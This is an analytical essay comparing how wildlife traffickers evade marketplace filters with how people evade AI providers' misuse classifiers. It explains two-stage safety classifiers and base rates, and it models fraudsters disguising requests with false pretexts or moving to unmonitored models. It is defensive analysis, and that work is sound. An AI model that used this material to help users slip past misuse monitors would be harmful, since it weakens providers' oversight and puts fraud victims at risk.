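# How illicit sellers adapt to automated detection, and what that means for monitoring AI misuse

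## How marketplaces and AI companies screen for abuse

Online marketplaces and AI companies both use software to check listings, posts or conversations against rules and block, remove or flag some of them. Marketplaces use this automated screening against banned goods, including ivory, live reptiles and other illegally traded wildlife, while AI companies use it against people who want a model's help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Screening changes the behaviour of the people it targets. Wildlife sellers have had since the late 2000s to adapt to it, much of that time in public view, and their history is a rough guide to what AI companies can expect from users who mean harm. The comparison is an inference, and it fits some kinds of evasion well and others badly.

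Most of the illegal online wildlife trade happens openly on ordinary shopping sites, social media and messaging services, while drug and arms dealers mainly keep to the dark web, according to *Monitoring online illegal wildlife trade* (2024), a review by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC). The main international wildlife trade treaty, CITES, took effect in 1975 and requires authorisation for cross-border trade in some 40,900 species. National laws add further rules, so a photograph of a carved tusk is seldom enough to tell whether its sale is legal.

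### How a marketplace screens

Screening starts with a rule about what sellers may list. In June 2007 the auction site eBay banned international sales of elephant ivory after an eight-country investigation by the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a charity (IFAW, 2007). In October 2008 eBay extended the ban to almost all ivory, and it began enforcing the wider ban in January 2009. Mongabay's *Ebay bans the sale of elephant ivory* (2008) noted an exception for objects made before 1900 that contain small amounts of ivory. eBay explained the wider ban by saying it could not make sure that the ivory on its site complied with complicated regulations, according to NBC New York's *eBay Bans Ivory Trading to Protect Endangered Elephants* (2008). A rule that permits some ivory requires a marketplace to judge each item's age, origin and paperwork. A near-total ban leaves the simpler question of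 whether an item is ivory, which software has some chance of answering.

The cheapest tool is the keyword filter, which compares the words of a listing with a list of suspect terms and either blocks a match or sends it to staff. The filter catches only the terms on its list, and the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online helps keep such lists current. IFAW and two other conservation bodies, WWF and the trade monitor TRAFFIC, launched the Coalition in 2018 with 21 member companies. It had 47 by 2021, according to WWF's *Tech companies remove or block 11.6 million listings for prohibited wildlife*, and 41 by the end of 2025, with more than 50 platforms between them. Members agree on common policies, train staff and share what they learn, partly to stop traffickers from moving to another platform. The Coalition's *2024 Progress Update* (2024) reports that more than 4,000 search terms have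 been passed to companies and law enforcement and 3,050 employees have been trained.

Text screening can't catch a product that a seller shows only in a picture, so companies also use image classifiers, which are models trained to sort images into classes such as "violates the rules" and "does not". eBay trained its first in 2023, for a single wildlife product, and has since built two more for other products, according to the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild*. One of these has led to hundreds of removals. A broader tool from IFAW and the Chinese search company Baidu covers 34 species with an average accuracy of 86%. It screened 430,000 suspicious images, identified 40,000 that showed targeted products and contributed to the removal of 15,000 posts. Accuracy counts missed violations and wrongly flagged images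 together, so the 86% figure doesn't show how many of each there were.

Marketplaces also take reports from people. The Coalition trains volunteers to look for protected wildlife on sale. They have reported suspicious listings as well as hundreds of new evasion tactics and search terms, which are now used to train an AI model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from approved organisations, and IFAW's *Trusted Flagger Annual Report 2025* covers its work under that law. Ordinary users may get less attention. One person interviewed for Eco-Business' *Illegal wildlife trade thrives on Facebook, report says* described reporting plainly illegal posts and receiving an automated reply that the posts broke no rule.

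After confirming a violation, marketplaces remove the listing and suspend some sellers' accounts. The distinction between removal and suspension matters because some sellers don't know they are breaking a rule. In Mongabay's *In wildlife traffickers, the internet finds a cancel target everyone agrees on* (2021), an IFAW director gave the example of someone selling a piece of ivory inherited from a grandmother. Coalition members had blocked 63.3 million listings and suspected sellers by December 2025, a total that grows with the number of members and their effort as well as with the amount of trafficking. In June 2026 Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, eBay, Etsy, Google, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok were among dozens of companies that publicly committed to end wildlife trafficking on their platforms, with an emphasis on AI detection. United for Wildlife (2026), the British royal initiative behind the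 pledge, presents it as the next step after the Coalition's work. The companies promised to explore methods, and the pledge has not yet produced results.

### How an AI provider screens

AI companies inspect prompts and outputs instead of listings, but their screening systems have parts similar to those of marketplaces. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 period, describes filters on what users type and what models produce, along with warnings, reduced access and bans for people who repeatedly trigger them. Current systems keep those parts, and have changed more in how they divide the work between checks that use few resources and checks that use many.

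Developers first train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists classifiers that run alongside the model as the next safeguard, followed by detection and disruption after misuse has occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage design for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches one of those subjects. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, determines which category of threat the response falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. The first stage does roughly the same job as the word "ivory" in a keyword filter, identifying the subject so that a closer check can determine whether there is an offence.

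Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a similar system. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a small classifier called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that considers the question and the answer together. Because the probe only passes exchanges on, it can frequently flag harmless ones without users noticing.

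Blocking is one of several responses. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025), and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. OpenAI also blocks some work that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Like eBay's 2008 rule, this restriction covers more than the harmful cases because a narrower one would be too hard to apply, though OpenAI exempts vetted users who can show who they are.

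Some misuse looks harmless one message at a time. To catch it, Anthropic uses software that summarizes interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. This can reveal, for example, an automated propaganda campaign in which each request is bland. This kind of later review requires a stored record of the conversations. Human investigators handle the serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. Leads come from the company's own tools, outside partners and public sources.

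Anthropic bans far more accounts than it could investigate in this way. It reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). These bans cover breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions as well as harmful use, so the increase does not mean that harmful use grew eightfold. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. This ratio does not show how often bans are wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lose an account.

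### Why rare offences are hard to screen

Recall is the share of real violations that a detector catches. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. Prevalence is how much violating activity exists, caught or not. If violations are rare enough, even a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can produce mostly false positives.

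Suppose an AI provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful conversations and misses five. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to check them all.

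The general formula, with prevalence as a fraction of all items, appears in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations in research papers:

share of flags that are correct = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Odds make it easier to see what drives the result. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. That is a strong test. But the odds started at 1 to 99,999, and multiplying them by 950 only brings them to about 1 to 105. Changing one assumption at a time shows where improvement pays:

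| Version of the example | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 harmful conversations instead of 100 | 9,500 | about 9,990 | 49% |

A second stage is useful because it can cut false positives, which helps a good deal, while even perfect recall would barely help. Suppose a slower check clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain, and a human team can read all of them. The second check lowers recall a little, and it can't catch harmful conversations that the first stage missed.

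Overlooking the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy, and the problem also appears in measured results. In *HALLMARK*'s tests, GPT-5.1 as a citation checker would be wrong in 24 of every 25 flags if 2% of citations were fabricated. A flag from that checker only about doubles the odds that a citation is fabricated, so the false alarms are due more to the weak test than to the low starting odds. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests language models on predicting unethical behaviour before it happens. Bad cases made up 8% of the total, a far higher share than in the invented example, yet no model it evaluated both caught at least three quarters of them and got 70% of its flags right.

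Production classifiers do much better on harmless traffic. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the previous generation of classifiers had added 0.38%. Even at 0.05%, 10 million harmless queries would lead to 5,000 wrong refusals, spread unevenly across users. A chemistry filter, for example, is likely to stop chemists by mistake most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier generation, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on the chemistry questions of a general exam and 26% on a set written for experts, though larger classifiers narrowed the gap.

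Recall on live traffic is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. OpenAI tests its monitor on borderline cases from real use, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. Such a test set measures recall only on the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. Wildlife researchers have the same trouble measuring prevalence. GI-TOC pooled 33 monitoring studies and found 103,491 suspicious adverts, three quarters of them from one Australian study. It considered the total a likely undercount.

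In *Use of Machine Learning to Detect Wildlife Product Promotion and Sales*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for ivory sales on Twitter. Over two weeks they collected 133,584 tweets that contained "ivory" or one of three code words, harmless-looking words that stand for the banned good. They had no labelled examples to train a classifier, so they used a topic model, software that groups short texts by the words that tend to occur together. Two of its 25 groups, containing 1,704 tweets, seemed to be about selling. The researchers read all of these and confirmed 43 as sales, about one in 40. The false positives included tweets about cocoa prices in Ivory Coast, a museum's salt cellar and ivory-coloured jewellery, as well as appeals never to buy ivory.

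They also ran a keyword filter over the same tweets, using six words such as "carved" and "antique". It returned 3,289 tweets, of which 46 were sales. The two methods together found 53 different sales tweets, which implies that both found 36, the topic model alone found 7, and the keywords alone found 10. Nobody read the more than 128,000 tweets that neither method picked out, so the recall of both is unknown. The "confirmed" sales are also less certain than that word suggests. The researchers could see Schreger lines, the cross-hatched grain of elephant ivory, in only 11 cases, and they left open whether any given sale was illegal. Six of the 53 tweets linked to eBay, ten years into its ivory ban.

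### The basic difference between the two

Studies of wildlife sellers and studies of AI misuse rarely cite each other. More broadly, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) notes that far less research looks across different kinds of online harm than within each of them. The paper's workshops with 43 experts covered child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism, but not wildlife. People who apply lessons from the ivory trade to AI misuse are mostly doing so without a study that examined both.

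The most important difference between the wildlife trade and AI misuse is whom the offender has to reach. Wildlife sellers have to be somewhat public because buyers must be able to find them. A code word is useless until strangers know it, and an investigator can learn it the same way they do. Someone misusing an AI model only needs the model to understand the request, and can phrase it differently every time. Charities, academics and volunteers can browse listings, but almost nobody outside the company sees an AI conversation, and the one person in a position to report it is usually the offender.

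In another respect, the AI provider is better placed than a marketplace to stop abuse. A marketplace hosts advertisements for goods it never handles, and once a seller has met a buyer, they can finish the deal elsewhere. The AI provider produces the output the offender wants and can check it before delivering it. A request also has to be clear enough for the model to act on, which gives a probe on the model's activations something to detect.

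## Why offenders adapt, and what limits them

When enforcement blocks one way of offending, some offenders stop and others find another way. Criminologists call the second response displacement and have spent decades measuring how often it happens. Computer scientists have studied a narrower case, in which spammers rewrite their messages until they get past a filter. Researchers in both fields often assume that offenders weigh the benefits of a change against its drawbacks. That assumption is enough for a simple model of how sellers and AI users will respond to tighter screening.

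### Kinds of displacement

*Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five kinds of displacement, in which offenders change their method, place, target, timing or type of crime. An ivory seller who stops writing "ivory" has changed method. One who leaves an auction site for a group whose posts only members can see has changed place, and a trader who switches to a species that nobody screens for has changed target.

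When new offenders take over from arrested ones, the guide calls this replacement rather than displacement, because no offender has moved. When a new account offers familiar goods online, a marketplace may be unable to tell whether a banned seller has come back (displacement) or a competitor has taken over the banned seller's customers (replacement).

A measure that displaces some crime can still reduce the total. If it prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another, there are 50 fewer crimes. Displacement can also make things worse if offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims. Sometimes offending also falls in places the measure never covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the enforcement reaches, or decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort.

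### How often displacement happens

In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting so that crime there becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the same center, breaks down the 572 separate checks for displacement or diffusion that they found in those evaluations:

| What might change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
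|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In the often-cited totals, displacement is no more common than its opposite, diffusion, but only because diffusion was well ahead in the checks that looked at place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Only 49 checks looked at changes of method, which matter most for anyone running a filter, and in those displacement was nearly twice as common as diffusion.

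The counts are also rough because, according to *Appendix A* of the center's guide, the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish it. Most evaluations did not allow a comparison of displaced crime with prevented crime. In the thirteen that did, less crime was displaced than prevented, on average.

Older reviews also suggest that displacement is often limited or absent. Eck found in 1993 that 30 of 33 studies reported little or no displacement. A year later, Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, though the other 60% reported some. A newer review by CREST, a British security research centre, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of the 33 that looked for diffusion, 30 (91%)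 found it. The 55% is consistent with Guerette and Bowers's 26% because they counted each check for displacement separately, whereas CREST counted a study if it found displacement of any kind. CREST also found little research on forms of displacement other than a change of place. Only one study reported a change of target, and only one reported a change of offender, in which port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam tightened security.

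The best evidence concerns hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on a few high-crime street corners or blocks. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement uncommon. But in Bogotá, where researchers randomly assigned 756 of 1,919 high-crime street segments to extra policing or city services, more property crime moved to nearby streets than the intensive patrols prevented. *When crime moves* also points out that only 40% of the hot spots studies reported analysing displacement, and argues that a bias towards publishing successes may hide more of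 it.

How far these findings apply to the internet depends on why street offenders so often stay where they are. The center's guide lists three factors: how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. Most offenders prefer places and methods they already know, so displacement becomes less likely the more distant the alternatives are. People who offend for money are more likely to look for a substitute, and career offenders more likely still, while opportunists tend to stop. Someone who lists an inherited ivory carving once will probably give up when the site removes it, but a dealer with stock to sell will probably keep trying.

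Distance matters much less online. In an account published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, the former head of Facebook's work against Islamic State wrote that the group's supporters could easily rebuild deleted accounts and try new tactics, and could plan on Telegram, where Facebook could not act. On this evidence, a low rate of displacement between streets is a poor guide to the rate between websites. The street studies may also undercount displacement, since police data from one neighbourhood wouldn't show that a burglar had taken up internet fraud.

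### Filters and the people who evade them

Most classifiers learn from past examples and work well only if future cases resemble them. Offenders break that condition when they change their behaviour in response to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this problem as a game between a filter and an adversary. The adversary gains something if a bad item passes, but loses something with each change made to disguise it. The adversary therefore looks for the changes that get the item through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. For example, a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

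They tested this on a collection of 2,412 ordinary emails and 481 spam messages. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail:

score of a word = log (frequency in spam ÷ frequency in ordinary mail)

The filter adds up the scores and flags a message whose total exceeds a threshold, so a spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of ordinary mail. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

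Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to account for this disguise. For each incoming message, it identified the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that one and added up their probabilities. It missed 93 spam messages, about as many as were missed before the spam was disguised, and flagged no ordinary mail by mistake.

In a second test, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, so that the message kept its meaning. This made it harder to evade the ordinary filter, which missed 408 messages instead of 481. But the evasion that remained was also harder to counter, and the filter that expected disguise missed 164. The two tests represented the text differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

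These results rest on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and gains, that the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked, and that the filter was trained on undisguised spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an adversary could learn enough about a filter to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple filters that add up weighted features. Keeping a filter's workings secret may therefore delay evasion without preventing it.

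When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, neither side won, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The filter began treating certain harmless words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the next filter no longer treated them as suspicious, and the spammer started using them again. A marketplace could start the same cycle by deleting an old code word from its list because nobody uses it any more.

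### A model of the seller's choice

A wildlife seller choosing where to advertise has a similar calculation to make. Suppose the seller picks the channel with the highest value:

value = (buyers reached × share who buy × margin) − (chance of detection × loss if detected) − cost of moving

In an invented example, a seller makes $50 on each item and loses $600, including seized stock and a closed account, if a marketplace or the police detect the sales. An open listing reaches 10,000 people, of whom 0.2% buy, so it sells 20 items. A closed group reaches only 1,000 people, but they are keener, so 1.2% buy and the seller makes 12 sales. Getting into the group costs $50.

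| Channel | Earned from sales | Expected loss | Cost of moving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open listing, 5% detection | $1,000 | $30 | $0 | $970 |
| Open listing, 90% detection | $1,000 | $540 | $0 | $460 |
| Closed group, 5% detection | $600 | $30 | $50 | $520 |

When detection is rare everywhere, the open listing is worth nearly twice as much as the group. Raising detection of open listings to 90% makes the group the better choice, by $520 to $460. The displacement is partial. Sales fall from 20 to 12, and the seller earns a little over half as much as before. A marketplace that looked only at its own site would conclude it had stopped all 20 sales, while a critic who looked only at the closed group would see 12 new ones and might call the policy a failure.

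The seller stops selling in the open when detection reaches 80%. Below that level, the seller sells as much in the open as before, but at greater risk. Real sellers have different margins and contacts, so they would switch at different points, and open sales across a marketplace would decline gradually.

The table assumes that the seller completes the sales before being detected. If screening blocks a listing before buyers see it, the seller misses out on the income as well as taking the loss, and in this example would move once detection passed about 32%. For the same reason, slow removal can leave most of the trade intact even when the marketplace eventually finds almost every illicit listing.

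### Do wildlife traders behave this way?

*How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* (Midgette and Gore, *PNAS*, August 2026) provides a partial test. This review compares the markets for elephant ivory, pangolin scales and succulent plants. It contains no new data and covers whole supply chains, from poachers to shops, so it bears only indirectly on how an online seller reacts to screening.

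Much of what they describe fits the model. They call the probability of punishment "vanishingly low", so the expected loss is small for most traders even though the penalties can be severe. (In the invented example, with 5% detection in the closed group, selling there would remain profitable until the loss exceeded $11,000.) Traders also respond when risk rises. Ivory keeps for years and pangolin scales for months or more, and traffickers have stockpiled scales to wait out periods of intense enforcement (displacement in time). Sellers of live plants can't wait as long, and many may leave the market quickly when costs rise.

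There is also evidence that traders switch between species. As tigers became scarcer, African lion bone replaced tiger bone in traditional medicine, and when lions declined, traders turned to South American jaguars. Midgette and Gore suggest that new protections for particular succulents could push collectors towards unprotected species, which they call a taxonomic balloon effect.

A model in which people respond to small changes in profit margin poorly describes many pangolin hunters. They sell the meat locally and once threw the scales away, so almost any price for scales is enough to make a catch worthwhile. A hunter in Nigeria might receive $5 to $10 for a kilogram of scales that costs $450 to $650 on illegal markets in Vietnam and China, so traffickers could pay hunters several times as much without raising the final price in proportion. The model may suit traffickers and online retailers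 better, but nobody has measured that, and few wildlife markets, if any, have enough data to show how buyers or sellers respond to prices.

Enforcement can also raise the margin, which is a more serious problem. Some buyers want a species because it is rare, and Midgette and Gore suggest that protection can then increase demand by making the species seem more exclusive. They found that prices of succulents rise with the risk of extinction, and that the price of pangolin scales seems to have risen for a time after the strictest trade ban. These are correlations, and a ban can also raise prices by making supply riskier. Either way, the effect could be large. If the margin in the invented example rose from $50 to $87.50, the seller would earn as much from 12 sales in the closed group as from 20 open ones before the crackdown.

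The review therefore gives some support for using the model to predict which way traders will move, but almost none for using it to predict how many will move or how much trade will survive.

### The same choice for someone misusing AI

For someone misusing an AI model, the gain is the usefulness of the answer, less whatever the person loses by disguising the request or by asking a weaker model. Detection removes that gain, because the provider blocks the answer:

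value = (chance of avoiding detection × usefulness of the answer) − (chance of detection × loss if detected) − cost of disguise or moving

In another invented example, a direct answer from the strongest model is worth $1,000 to a fraudster, and getting caught costs $100 in lost accounts and time.

| Route | Usefulness of the answer | Chance of detection | Cost of disguise or moving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
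| Ask the strongest model directly | $1,000 | 95% | $0 | −$45 |
| Disguise the request | $600 | 30% | $20 | $370 |
| Use a weaker model that nobody monitors | $400 | 0% | $50 | $350 |

Disguise is narrowly the fraudster's best option. If the provider detected more than about 33% of disguised requests, the fraudster would switch to the weaker, unmonitored model and still be $350 better off than by giving up. The provider could not reduce that $350, because it depends entirely on how good the unmonitored model is. Screening would then have cut the value of misuse by about two thirds, from $1,000 for an unscreened answer to $350. If the weaker model's answer were worth $800, the same screening would cut the value of misuse by only a quarter.

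The comparison with wildlife sellers fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A fraud operation that writes messages every day needs lasting access, much as a seller needs a lasting shopfront, and repeated bans reduce its earnings. But someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs to succeed only once. Kinds of misuse also differ in how useful an imperfect answer is. A slightly clumsier scam email may work almost as well as a polished one, while technical instructions with one wrong step may be useless. Some people misuse AI to cause harm or prove a point, and the value of those goals is hard to express in dollars.

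### Five predictions

The two versions of the model, together with the spam experiments, lead to five predictions.

1. Offenders try cheap disguise first. Changing a word, or giving an AI model a pretext (a false innocent purpose), takes minutes and lets the offender keep using the best marketplace or model. Moving means giving up buyers or quality. If sellers routinely left a site without first changing how they wrote their listings, this prediction would be wrong.

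2. The need to be understood limits disguise. As a code word becomes more obscure, the share who buy falls. The limit is looser for AI misuse, where only the model has to understand. It also loosens as models get better at working out what a user means, unless the monitoring software improves as quickly.

3. Offenders leave a watched channel only if enough value survives the move. Sellers with loyal customers should go sooner than those who depend on strangers finding them. Among AI users, those with easy tasks should go sooner than those who need the strongest model.

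4. Offenders replace banned accounts until a replacement costs more than it earns. If an account earns $40 a week and a new one costs $25, replacing it pays as long as each account lasts more than about four and a half days. A company can therefore make bans more effective by finding accounts sooner or by making new ones more expensive, and halving an account's life has the same effect as doubling its price.

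5. Activity shifts to weaker services and to whatever the rules leave out. Where nobody checks, or no rule applies, the expected loss drops out of the calculation, and even a poor channel can become the best one available. The prediction would fail if a large service tightened its screening and neither its less guarded competitors nor the goods and uses missing from its rules saw any increase.

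## Code words, price codes and false purposes

Some online sellers of ivory call it "ox bone" or give it another harmless name. Researchers have counted disguises like this in wildlife adverts several times, but they have seldom measured whether sellers adopted them because of screening. A code word in a listing doesn't show that the seller chose it for that reason, since many trades had slang before anyone filtered it, and some sellers don't know what their carving is made of.

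### Ivory under other names

Eight years into eBay's ivory ban, sellers were still offering ivory there under other descriptions. Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, began with 30 code words and phrases that IFAW had identified by 2014. They dropped those that were redundant, too general or hard to translate, which left 19. Between 18 January and 5 February 2017, they searched for each one in the antiques sections of eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites. If a search returned more than 5,000 listings, they examined only the first 100. They identified elephant ivory mainly by the Schreger lines visible in photographs, so their count was probably too low.

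The searches produced 15,152 listings, and 183 of the items were ivory, offered by 113 sellers. Only about one listing in 80 was what the researchers were after, so even a known code word is a weak clue by itself. Six of the 19 words accounted for nearly 80% of the finds. Words that worked well on one national site also tended to work well on the others, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.88. Alfino and Roberts suggest that traders may be settling on shared conventions across languages. Their method could not have found a code that only Italians use, though, because they searched for translations of an English list. (They published the words as letters of the alphabet, to avoid spoiling them for investigators.)

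The study has no count from before the ban and none of ivory sold under its own name, so it shows that sellers used code words but not that they switched to them. IFAW had a list of these words by 2014, and sellers were still using them in 2017. This suggests that eBay was not acting on the words consistently and that sellers therefore had little reason to drop them.

Other researchers avoided the problem of unknown codes by searching for a type of object. Netsuke are small Japanese carvings, and many older ones are elephant ivory. On 17 March 2018 the researchers collected 3,214 netsuke listings from eBay's UK site and compared the material each seller named with what the photographs showed. They judged 72 pieces likely to be elephant ivory and another 72 possibly so. Only one seller had entered ivory as the material, and spelled it "IVERY". Sellers most often labelled ivory as bone, and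 42 of the 72 likely pieces were among the 512 listings described as bone or antler.

In these counts, sellers labelled 58% of the likely ivory and 15% of the other carvings as bone or antler, so the label multiplies the odds that a netsuke is ivory by about four (0.58 ÷ 0.15). An inspector could use the label to decide where to look first, but a filter that blocked it would remove about eleven other carvings for every likely ivory one.

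A month later, 38 of the 72 had sold, and only one had been taken down before its sale ended. Eight more listings had disappeared before the researchers could study their photographs. Even if all eight were ivory and eBay removed every one, that makes nine removals out of 80 listings. Some of the mislabelling was probably innocent, because sellers also described resin and other artificial materials as bone, which can't have been an attempt to get round the ivory ban.

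### Emoji and price codes on Facebook

Xu, Cai and Mackey (2020), in *The illegal wildlife digital market*, studied Chinese-language sales on Facebook. Their program imitated a user typing wildlife terms into the search bar, including 36 related to ivory, four to hawksbill turtle and three to rhino. It collected 10,303 posts over 45 days in March and April 2019. Two of the researchers read every post and, with almost perfect agreement, identified 639 sales posts by 268 users. Of the 638 that contained text, 301 (47%) used code words in place of the species name, and another 21 used an animal emoji. Code words were more common for elephants (64% of posts) than for rhinos (46%) or tigers (27%). In five posts, the sellers used text such as "Check it out!" and relied on the picture to show the product.

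Xu and colleagues write that some sellers had switched from plain description to emoji and code words, but they give no earlier figure for comparison. The 47% also depends on their search terms, because a search finds posts with the codes it includes and misses most posts with the codes it omits. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

*How Wildlife Traffickers Are Using Coded Language to Sell Protected Animals* (Postma, 2026) describes nine Facebook groups in and around Jakarta, Indonesia, with more than 70,000 members in total. One group's "About" text told members to "prioritise using codes so the group stays safe from being banned".

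In eight of the nine groups, members wrote prices in code. A letter stands for a banknote and the number after it for how many. A is the 100,000-rupiah note, worth about $6, and B is the 50,000 note, so A3 means 300,000 rupiah. When one member asked what A2 would buy, they got 69 replies offering otters, owls, civets and geckos. The code hides the fact that the animal is for sale, though the animal itself is usually visible in the photograph. Facebook prohibits trading animals but not posting pictures of them, so the price is the part of the advert most worth hiding.

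Some of the shorthand was standard among animal traders rather than a disguise. Members of all nine groups, for example, used "WC" for wild-caught. A seller who uses it in an Indonesian advert comes close to admitting a crime, since selling a wild-caught animal without a permit is illegal there even if the species is unprotected.

Three of the groups had been running for at least five years with a code that a newcomer could learn in a minute. Bellingcat, the open-source investigation group that published Postma's work, asked Meta whether its systems could detect the price codes or "WC". Meta replied that bad actors constantly change their tactics and that it invests in detection, but it did not answer the question. Meta then closed all nine groups.

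The codes also did little to hide who was behind the adverts. Bellingcat found a phone number in posts by one group's administrator and traced it to five more profiles that posted similar animals. Adverts linked to that number offered vulnerable species in six of the nine groups. The person who answered the phone confirmed managing all six accounts but denied selling any animals. Investigators believe a single broker was behind them. Sellers have to give buyers a way to contact them, and a phone number is harder to change than a code word.

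Some of the broker's photographs came from a pet shop that reporters from Mongabay (2026) visited. The shop also sold through Tokopedia, Indonesia's largest online marketplace, where it filed many of its 71 listings under books, toys and other inanimate goods. Filing animals in the wrong category is another easy disguise, aimed at software that checks some categories more closely than others. The manager said Tokopedia had eventually suspended the account for selling squirrels.

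### A before-and-after comparison

The Jakarta notice shows why those sellers used codes, but not how many people changed their language or when. The best evidence on that comes from outside the wildlife trade. Instagram tried to suppress hashtags that promoted eating disorders by blocking searches for some and attaching warnings to others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) covers 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that includes the change. Users had moved to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, and the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. The communities around these variants also showed 15 to 30% more participation and support for disordered eating.

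This is good evidence that blocking words changes the words people use, but weaker evidence that it made the communities worse. The people who followed a tag through several misspellings were probably already the most committed, and anyone who lost interest left no variant to count. Unlike ivory sellers, these users wanted company rather than customers, but they too needed strangers to be able to find them.

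### Why codes leak

In the University of Kent's *Illegal ivory dealers starting to use similar code words* (2018), Roberts said that market conditions were forcing traders to standardise their code words to find buyers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) contrasts encryption, which is meant to keep other people out, with "algospeak", the altered language people use to get past moderation software while still being understood by a broad audience.

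So somebody has to teach buyers the code, often in public. Once enough buyers know a term, a seller who drops it loses some of them, so everyone has a reason to keep using it. By then investigators have had time to learn it too. A guide for journalists from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) recommends searching for code words alongside species names and mentions a list of 1,170 search words that members of the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online compiled.

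A leaked code is more useful for detection when few people use it innocently. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to write "A3" beneath a photograph of an owl, so a filter that combined the two could be fairly precise. But most people who write "bone" aren't selling elephant ivory. Ordinary words like this help sellers avoid detection even after their coded meaning is widely known, though buyers may also take them literally unless the photograph makes the meaning clear.

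### How software finds a code word

Moderators can look for new code words without waiting for someone to report them. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds candidate code words from the sentences around them. It uses BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. For drug slang, it works as follows.

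1. Start with a list of plain drug names and a large collection of posts. Find every sentence that contains one of the names, and blank the name out.
2. Train BERT further on the same posts and have it guess each missing word. Keep a sentence only if a drug name is among its five best guesses. This throws out sentences such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which would fit almost anything.
3. For each remaining sentence, take the probability that BERT gives to every word in its vocabulary. Add these up across the sentences:

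score of a word = sum, over all kept sentences, of the probability that the word fills the blank

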